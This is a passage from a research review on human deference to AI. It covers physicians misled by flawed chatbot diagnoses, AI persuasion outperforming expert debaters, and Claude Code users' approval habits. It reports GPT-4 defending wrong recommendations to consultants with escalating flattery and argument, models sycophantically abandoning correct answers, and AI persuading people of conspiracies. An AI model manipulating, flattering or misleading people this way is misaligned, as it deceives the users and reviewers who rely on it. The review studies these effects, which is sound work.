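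In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When nothing was at stake, people without the chatbot answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it only 9.2%, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it.

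Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to consult the chatbot, those with money at stake did so less often. Across all three experiments with payment, the share of correct answers among people with the chatbot rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. They still declined no more than 8% of the questions. The improvement looks small compared with that in Shaw and Nave's third study, which suggests that payment helps less without feedback, although film details are also harder to work out by thinking.

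In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, and people declined about as rarely as they did when they had to ask for it. Recruitment software often works this way, showing a score before the recruiter has read anything.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this behaviour cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and someone used to good answers from chatbots could reasonably expect one to know about a film. The experiments show the harm that expectation does when it is mistaken, and how readily people give up saying "I don't know", but not that the expectation was foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might differ with an AI that is usually right.

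People do not defer to AI on every decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it offered more facts and justified its recommendations more often. Donations nevertheless did not differ between the groups. A donation depends partly on what the giver values, so there may have been no correct answer to adopt. The result is also a reason not to infer an AI's influence from how convincing people say they find it.

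### Physicians given wrong advice

A doctor has more relevant knowledge than someone solving a puzzle online, and more reason to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources.

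Half of the physicians received the six recommendations unaltered, and the other half received them with deliberate errors in three. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the group without errors and 73.3% in the group with them. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group without errors and 76.1% in the group with them.

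These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the errors affected only the other three, the average loss on those would be about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have done without AI. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial also does not show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

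The next trial gave some physicians a sign that a recommendation might be wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, recruited 72 AI-trained physicians and again put errors into three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation, both derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The physicians may have examined the doubtful cases more carefully, or they may have deferred to the traffic light instead of the chatbot, which would also raise their scores if the light was usually right.

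Specialists can defer strongly to wrong advice even when it comes without any explanation. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

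Deference may not depend on the advice coming from a machine either. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI or to a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. In the cooperation experiment by Klingbeil and others, however, only the AI's advice had a significant effect. The results might differ because physicians are used to consulting colleagues.

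Doctors also fail to follow good advice. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. If the physicians had adopted its answers as readily as Shaw and Nave's participants did, they would have scored much closer to 92%. The trial did not measure why they scored lower than the model, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

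How much people benefit from AI advice seems to depend on what they already know. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased output markedly reduced the gain. The less experienced physicians had more to gain from the advice, but they were probably also less able than specialists to judge it.

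### When an explanation helps people catch a mistake

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations help when checking the explanation is easier than solving the task. If an AI tool rejects a CV and points to two full-time jobs with overlapping dates, the recruiter can check that in seconds. If the tool instead writes a paragraph about "limited evidence of leadership", she has to assess the whole career to know whether the paragraph is fair. The explanation then saves her no work, and she will be tempted to accept it.

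Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking could also explain why AI has improved detection in screening but not open-ended diagnosis. In screening, the doctor need only look at the area the software marked. No trial in his review tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

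Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

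| What the radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Matched the model's diagnosis when it was right | Matched it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the ranked list, a match means that the radiologist gave the top diagnosis.

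In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw an AI model's step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They did better mainly because they accepted correct diagnoses more often, and because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model's answer and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, the reasoning made no significant difference. Whether an explanation was correct also had little effect on whether radiologists accepted the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to evaluate the advice critically, but their figures support a more modest claim.

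The ranked list had the most surprising result, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop considering others. But the comparison rests on few cases. The model's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave the list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it gave its reasoning, and these were not all the same cases.

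Other studies have found that explanations can make matters worse. *The Decision to Verify* cites work by Si and others (2024) in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. In the study of rare blood diseases, adding step-by-step reasoning did not offset the harm from biased output. One possible reason, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), is that describing a system as "reasoning" or "understanding" leads people to credit it with human abilities, and they may then defer to it where nobody has demonstrated its competence. This argument is conceptual, and the radiologists' results do not clearly support it, since visible reasoning did not make them accept more wrong diagnoses.

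Even a careful reader of an AI's explanation may be checking a reason that did not produce the output. Sánchez notes that many AI explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction, and they do not reproduce how the system reached it. Spitzer and colleagues make a related point about language models, whose stated reasons can differ from what drove the answer. A recruiter might read that a candidate scored well for "clear communication", look at the CV and agree, when the tool had favoured the CV because its own model had written it. Although she can check whether the candidate communicates clearly, the explanation gives her no way to tell whether that was the reason for the score.

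## How persuasive are AI systems, and what happens when a professional argues with one?

In text conversations, AI systems change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, apparently because they supply more information in the same time. When challenged, some models have defended wrong answers and others have abandoned right ones, so a model's response to a challenge is a poor guide to whether its original answer was correct. The evidence on persuasion is extensive and recent, but that on professionals comes mainly from one consultancy and a model released in 2023.

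Most of the experiments described so far gave people an answer to accept or reject. A chatbot can also answer objections and give more reasons when asked. If a recruiter doubts a ranking and asks the tool to justify it, whether the recruiter accepts the ranking may depend on how well the tool argues as well as on whether it is right.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with increasingly skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted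 with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by providing information. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To help them, the researchers let them choose the policies that everyone argued about, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

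| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each earlier conversation had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated individual effect above the AI average.

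AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human came from. AI's lead was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. A recruiter's professional knowledge may protect her better than general familiarity with policy, but these experiments did not test experts on their own subject.

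When 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. This decline matters a great deal for an election campaign that wants to change votes months later, but it is less reassuring for an employer, because a recruiter may approve a shortlist within minutes of reading the AI's case for it.

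### Length, speed and the number of claims

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each one. The AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI systems' lead, Hackenburg and colleagues had some of the systems write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The restricted systems had about as many exchanges per conversation as the unrestricted ones, so shorter conversations do not explain the change.

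The restriction also reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over humans.

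This is good evidence that the volume of information matters, but the mechanism remains partly unclear. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They also did not randomly assign the number of claims, so groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways that making more claims could persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Someone who is impressed by the number is not reasoning well, though someone who changes her mind because of one good argument among 37 may be. The data do not show which of the three explanations is right.

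A hiring tool has the same speed advantage over a recruiter, since it can produce a page of reasons while she types a sentence. But the AI systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade strangers about politics, and an employer would not normally tell a hiring tool to persuade. The participants were also paid to take part and had no responsibility for the outcome. The 12.9 points are therefore not an estimate of how much a tool would change a recruiter's rating of a candidate.

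### Changing opinions and changing actions

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

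By contrast, in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues described earlier, talking to a chatbot made no difference to what people gave. The results may differ because that chatbot was advising people on a decision, while the AI in the Save the Children experiment had instructions to raise money.

A persuasive effect on opinions does not reliably predict an effect on actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both effects in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website, using their name and email address. The AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

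The researchers then compared different versions of the AI and found no evidence that those that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and conversation type was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the techniques increased them most, by 23.7 points.

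The correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they do not rule out that people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. They also rest on few data points, and the eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes a relationship hard to detect. The difference between the two outcomes is still plausible, because the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause and increased signatures mostly among those who already did. People who already agree with a petition need a reason to act, which more facts about the issue may not provide.

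A study that measures only opinions could overstate or understate AI's influence on actions such as approving a shortlist. A recruiter might rate a candidate more highly after reading the AI's argument and still not invite him to an interview. She might also approve a list she finds unconvincing because she has to send the hiring manager something by five o'clock.

### Persuasion and accuracy

AI persuades by giving information, which may be good news. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that the models change minds as people do, by "citing evidence and making arguments", rather than with magic words. On this view, someone who changes her mind after hearing new evidence is still using her judgement.

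The argument depends on the evidence being true, or at least on people being able to tell when it is false. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in the conversations with an automated process that searched the web. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as closely associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think that the partner had "lied or made things up".

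An AI can also persuade people of something untrue when someone instructs it to. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The AI could increase belief in the theory as well as reduce it.

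These findings show that an AI can persuade without being accurate, but not that the most persuasive models are the least accurate. Accuracy varied widely between the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and some made a larger share of accurate claims than the human persuaders did. Stafford's optimism may therefore be justified for a model that gets its facts right. But a recruiter cannot tell whether she has been using such a model from how well informed she feels after a conversation.

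### When consultants challenged GPT-4

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues studied conversations between GPT-4 and consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to see what happens when professionals question an AI's advice. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious clothing company's brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's output by asking it to clarify or justify its suggestions, or by pointing out inconsistencies.

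GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation, even when that recommendation was wrong, and did so more intensely as the consultants pressed harder. At first it produced more statistics and analysis. If a consultant persisted, its replies added apologies, flattery and promises of more effort and transparency, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions produced a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. The researchers call this escalation "persuasion bombing".

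They sorted the tactics into the three kinds of appeal in Aristotle's account of rhetoric. The hiring examples in the table are invented.

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did | What it might look like in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors but treated them as minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed the consultant for not providing data | The tool admits that it misread a date, calls this a small slip and keeps the ranking |
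| Logic (logos) | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures, and reframed the analysis to support the same conclusion | The tool scores both candidates on five qualities that nobody asked about |
| Emotion (pathos) | Repeated the consultant's wording, agreed with their comments, wrote as "we" and expressed confidence about the outcome | The tool thanks the recruiter for a thoughtful question and calls the ranking "our choice" |

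A summary of the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Validating LLM Output?*, emphasises how much unrequested data and analysis GPT-4 gave the consultants. This resembles Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the number of claims, although nobody had told GPT-4 to persuade the consultants.

Sorting replies this way involves judgement. A consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify a figure is inviting a calculation, and an honest analyst would supply one too. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) makes a similar objection, arguing that the model was imitating how people respond when asked to validate an answer, as its developers designed it to do. He also considers the 2023 model dated and doubts that the business case had a correct answer.

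The criticism about the model's age is fair, because newer models may respond differently. The doubt about the case is weaker. The case appears to be the one used in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a larger experiment at BCG, where graders marked each recommendation as correct or incorrect and 84% of the consultants working without AI got it right. Downes may well be right about why GPT-4 replied as it did, but that explanation would not help a consultant who was given one reason after another for choosing the wrong brand.

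### What the consultants decided

The larger experiment took place in 2023. Of its 758 consultants, 373 worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because they expected GPT-4 to handle it badly. The researchers assigned 244 of the 373 to use GPT-4 and gave about half of the 244 a short introduction to writing prompts. The 72 consultants in the persuasion study were probably among the 244, since the firm, the model and the type of task match.

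The total of 4,339 prompts that Walsh gives for the persuasion study also suggests that they came from the larger group of 244 people, an average of about 18 each. If the 72 had written them all, they would have averaged about 60 each, in a task that took consultants with GPT-4 about half an hour.

| Consultants working on the business problem | Correct recommendation | Average rating for coherence |
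|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84% | 5.9 |
| With GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 |
| With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 therefore made consultants less likely to choose the right brand, but graders found their recommendations more coherent. A partner who read only the finished memos could have preferred the ones that were more often wrong. The difference between the two groups with GPT-4 may be due to chance, but the introduction to prompting clearly did not solve the problem.

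This is the best evidence here on professional decisions, but it does not isolate the effect of arguing with the model. Some consultants may have accepted GPT-4's first answer and never seen its later attempts to persuade. Walsh's account of the persuasion study describes the replies in detail but does not give the number of consultants who changed a correct recommendation after challenging the model. Randazzo told Walsh that people are persuaded or "just simply beaten down", a plausible interpretation that does not establish how often either happens.

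The task matters too. Another 385 consultants worked on a new product, a task the researchers expected to suit GPT-4. Those who used GPT-4 completed more of the work, finished faster and produced better answers. The consultants could not easily tell which kind of task they had. A firm that banned the tool because of the brand recommendation would lose these benefits.

Members of the research team also looked at how the 244 consultants had used GPT-4. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe three styles of work:

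- About 60% of the consultants, whom they call cyborgs, worked with GPT-4 throughout the task and often challenged its output.
- About 27%, the self-automators, handed over whole stretches of work and accepted the results with little or no editing.
- About 14%, the centaurs, used GPT-4 only for selected parts and kept control of the analysis.

The centaurs recommended the correct brand most often. Some of the cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work, as guides to using AI often advise, and believed it when it confidently defended a wrong answer. This is persuasion in the sense used earlier, since these consultants were paying attention and looking for mistakes.

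Consultants chose their own style, so the comparison does not prove that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Those who kept control may have been better at the problem anyway. But the comparison does suggest that a company cannot judge how well its staff review a model's work by how much they talk to it. Someone who sends 30 sceptical messages may look more careful than someone who sends three and does the analysis herself.

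### When the model gives way

A model can also fail through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In an argument, a sycophantic model can withdraw a correct answer because the user objected. Sycophancy comes partly from how developers train models, which a later section covers.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how often models, including versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, changed their answers when a user disagreed. They switched to the user's answer 56.1% of the time on average when the user gave a full argument for it, and 84.5% of the time when the user made a type of casual challenge called the "Sure Rebuttal". In the more formal challenges, models switched more often when the user supplied more reasoning. This would be sensible if the reasoning were good, but it makes the effect of the casual challenge harder to defend.

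The models' answers also depended on how the disagreement was presented. GPT-4.1 sided with the challenger in 36.2% of cases when the researchers presented the full argument as a user's reply, and in 26.5% when they asked it to judge between the two answers. GPT-4o-mini sided with the challenger more often when it was asked to judge. A model may therefore assess a disagreement differently depending on whether users present it as their own objection.

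These percentages include cases in which the model's first answer was wrong, so changing it could be an improvement. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o-mini started with a correct answer but accepted misinformation after several rounds of argument. When the researchers asked the original question again without the persuasive arguments, the model's answer had still changed. This suggests that it had done more than politely agree with the user.

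GPT-4 defended its answers to consultants, while later OpenAI models gave way easily in sycophancy tests, but the situations differed as well as the models. The consultants often asked GPT-4 to justify a long recommendation that rested on many judgements, so it could concede a detail and keep its conclusion. In those tests, the user proposed a rival answer, which the model could simply adopt. A model can also flatter the user and resist an objection in the same reply, as GPT-4 did when it told a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and then repeated its recommendation.

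### Why the model's reaction is a poor test

Suppose a hiring tool ranks one candidate below another, citing "limited evidence of leadership". The recruiter replies that the lower-ranked candidate managed a team of twelve for four years. The tool's response thanks her and calls this relevant experience, but it keeps the ranking and adds a table that gives the other candidate higher scores for "strategic influence" and "growth potential". The job description mentions neither quality. If she takes the table to be the result of a reassessment, she may give up a sound objection.

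The next day, the tool correctly reports that a candidate, whose CV says she graduates next summer, will finish too late to start in September. The recruiter has confused her with someone else and thinks she graduates this summer, so she asks whether the tool is sure. The tool apologises and moves the candidate onto the shortlist. The recruiter now believes she has caught a mistake, and the record shows a human reviewer correcting the AI.

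Questioning a model's answers works as a test only if the model responds differently when it is right than when it is wrong. If a tool gives a recruiter 100 answers, 80 of them right, and the recruiter challenges them all in the same way, the challenges can help identify the 20 wrong answers only if the tool responds differently on those 20.

| Tool's behaviour when challenged | Right answers it defends | Wrong answers it defends | Right answers it withdraws | Wrong answers it withdraws |
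|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually defends its answer | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Usually gives way | 12 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 |

With the first tool, 82% of the answers it defends are right, compared with 80% before she asked anything. She has learned almost nothing by questioning it, although the extra reasons it gave may have made her more confident. If she takes a withdrawal as proof of a mistake, she will reject eight right answers to remove four wrong ones. With the second tool, 80% of the answers are right whether it defends or withdraws them, so she learns nothing from its reaction.

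The numbers are invented, and a better model would do better. Questioning a tool would be well worthwhile if it defended nearly all of its right answers and withdrew nearly all of its wrong ones. A reviewer should also want a tool to defend a right answer when the user is mistaken. But she cannot tell from one conversation whether she has such a tool, because a firm defence or an apology looks much the same whether or not it is justified. An employer could find out only by challenging the tool on cases to which the employer already knew the answers.

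In practice, a recruiter challenges the answers she has reason to doubt. That reason may be good evidence, and it remains so whatever the tool replies. The team of twelve was on the CV before she mentioned it, and the table of scores didn't change that.

Asking the tool questions can still help if the reply contains something the recruiter can check elsewhere. For example, she can ask where the CV gives the graduation date and read the line the tool points to. Opening the CV would have settled both of her disputes in less time than she spent arguing. Walsh reports that the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, using other models as critics and teaching staff to recognise persuasive tactics.

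## What changes after months of relying on AI?

After months of relying on AI, people approve more of its actions without looking at each one. They may also get worse at working without it, although the evidence for this is thin and disputed. It is harder to say whether they hand over judgements about what matters, because the only large study of this looked at private conversations. Studies of long-term use depend mainly on records of ordinary work, where several things change at once and researchers often don't know the right answer.

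### Approving without looking

The most detailed records of approval habits come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as editing files or running commands, as well as answer questions. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. Users could also interrupt it while it worked or switch on automatic approval.

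Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does between receiving an instruction and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted it in around 9%.

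The rise in automatic approval is what we would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency, in which each action that turns out well makes the next check seem less necessary. Anthropic favours a different explanation, that experienced users still supervise the agent but let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the extra interruptions show that users are still paying attention.

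The interruptions are weaker evidence of attention than they appear. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they switch to automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it, so interruptions would probably rise even if they watched no more closely. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. According to Anthropic, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. The Decoder, a technology news site, commented that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even at the higher rate, they let 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

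But the figures don't prove neglect either. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months of signing up are unusually keen users, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Some may have changed a default setting they never liked. The agent was also getting better, and it can be sensible to check a better tool less often. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

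Choosing between the two readings requires knowing whether users notice mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this using a seeded error, a known mistake placed among real cases to measure how many errors reviewers catch. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

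Many testers had evidently begun to approve by reflex. This happened within a single session, so it is only indirect evidence about habits that form over months. Having no code of their own to protect may have made the testers careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them.

An automated check that Anthropic applied to the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check let through, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It published the figures when it announced that the check would replace step-by-step approval as the default on its individual and team plans.

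Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, which could be reasonable because most commands are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, though some of those rejections may only be requests for a small change. The contrast still suggests that people keep judging the direction of the work after they have stopped judging individual steps.

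Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users with more expertise handed over more work at a time. An instruction from a user rated as an expert in the task led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by users rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. The comparison is partly circular, because an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it treated a user's corrections of the agent as a sign of expertise.

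Both readings therefore seem right, but about different decisions. Experienced users neglect the small steps and supervise the plan. This can work in software because failed tests alert the programmer to many of the mistakes nobody caught earlier, but a recruiter who stops opening rejected files gets no such alert. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or look different in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

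The change of default also shows how an organisation can lose an approval step without anyone there deciding to remove it. If a team's agent stopped showing permission prompts in August 2026 because its maker changed a setting, the team deliberately delegated those approvals only if someone there considered the change.

### Handing over judgements about what matters

Some decisions are judgements of value. For example, a recruiter has to decide whether a career break should count against a candidate, and no test will show that she got it wrong. If she asks an AI tool often enough, its answers could gradually replace her own judgement or her employer's.

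In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of change in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but push her, without her noticing, towards the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and ask the AI to draft her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, submitting it won't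 express what she values.

Under this definition, someone who defers to an AI is not disempowered if she ends up with true beliefs and a choice that fits her values. The definition also makes disempowerment hard to measure, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had an AI model rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale from none to severe.

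Severe ratings were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with this rating. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. When conversations involved value judgements, users typically asked the AI for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong". The AI gave one, often on the character of someone in the user's life, and the user rarely disputed it.

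These rates are approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some ended relationships or filed documents because of it. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not fit their values. Many of these users had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

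Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but their method could easily miss one, because someone whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret, and someone who regrets taking advice may not return to the same conversation to say so.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People talked to Claude more about personal subjects, which explains part of the increase, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New models came out at about the same time. The people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes. They also did not follow individual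 users, so the trend doesn't show that people hand over more to AI the longer they use it.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that the user's actions or value judgements had been distorted. An employer who asked staff whether they were happy with an AI tool could therefore miss the problem. A later section discusses why this finding matters to developers who train models on user approval.

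This is weak evidence about organisations. The conversations were private, and the highest rates came from subjects, such as relationships, that seldom arise in hiring decisions. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner may consult nobody else, whereas a recruiter has written criteria, a hiring manager and employment law to constrain her. A shift could be harder for the recruiter to notice, though, because she is supposed to apply her employer's values. These may differ from her own, so she may feel no discomfort when a shortlist departs from them.

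Relying on an AI tool for months can change the standards people use to make decisions, without anyone choosing the change. Suppose a company wants to hire people who have changed careers, but its AI tool writes summaries that praise "steady progression". After reading several hundred of them, a recruiter may start to treat steady progression as the mark of a good candidate. The company could check for this by comparing her recent decisions with the criteria it set before she had the tool. No study has yet measured how often such shifts happen.

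### Endoscopists before and after AI

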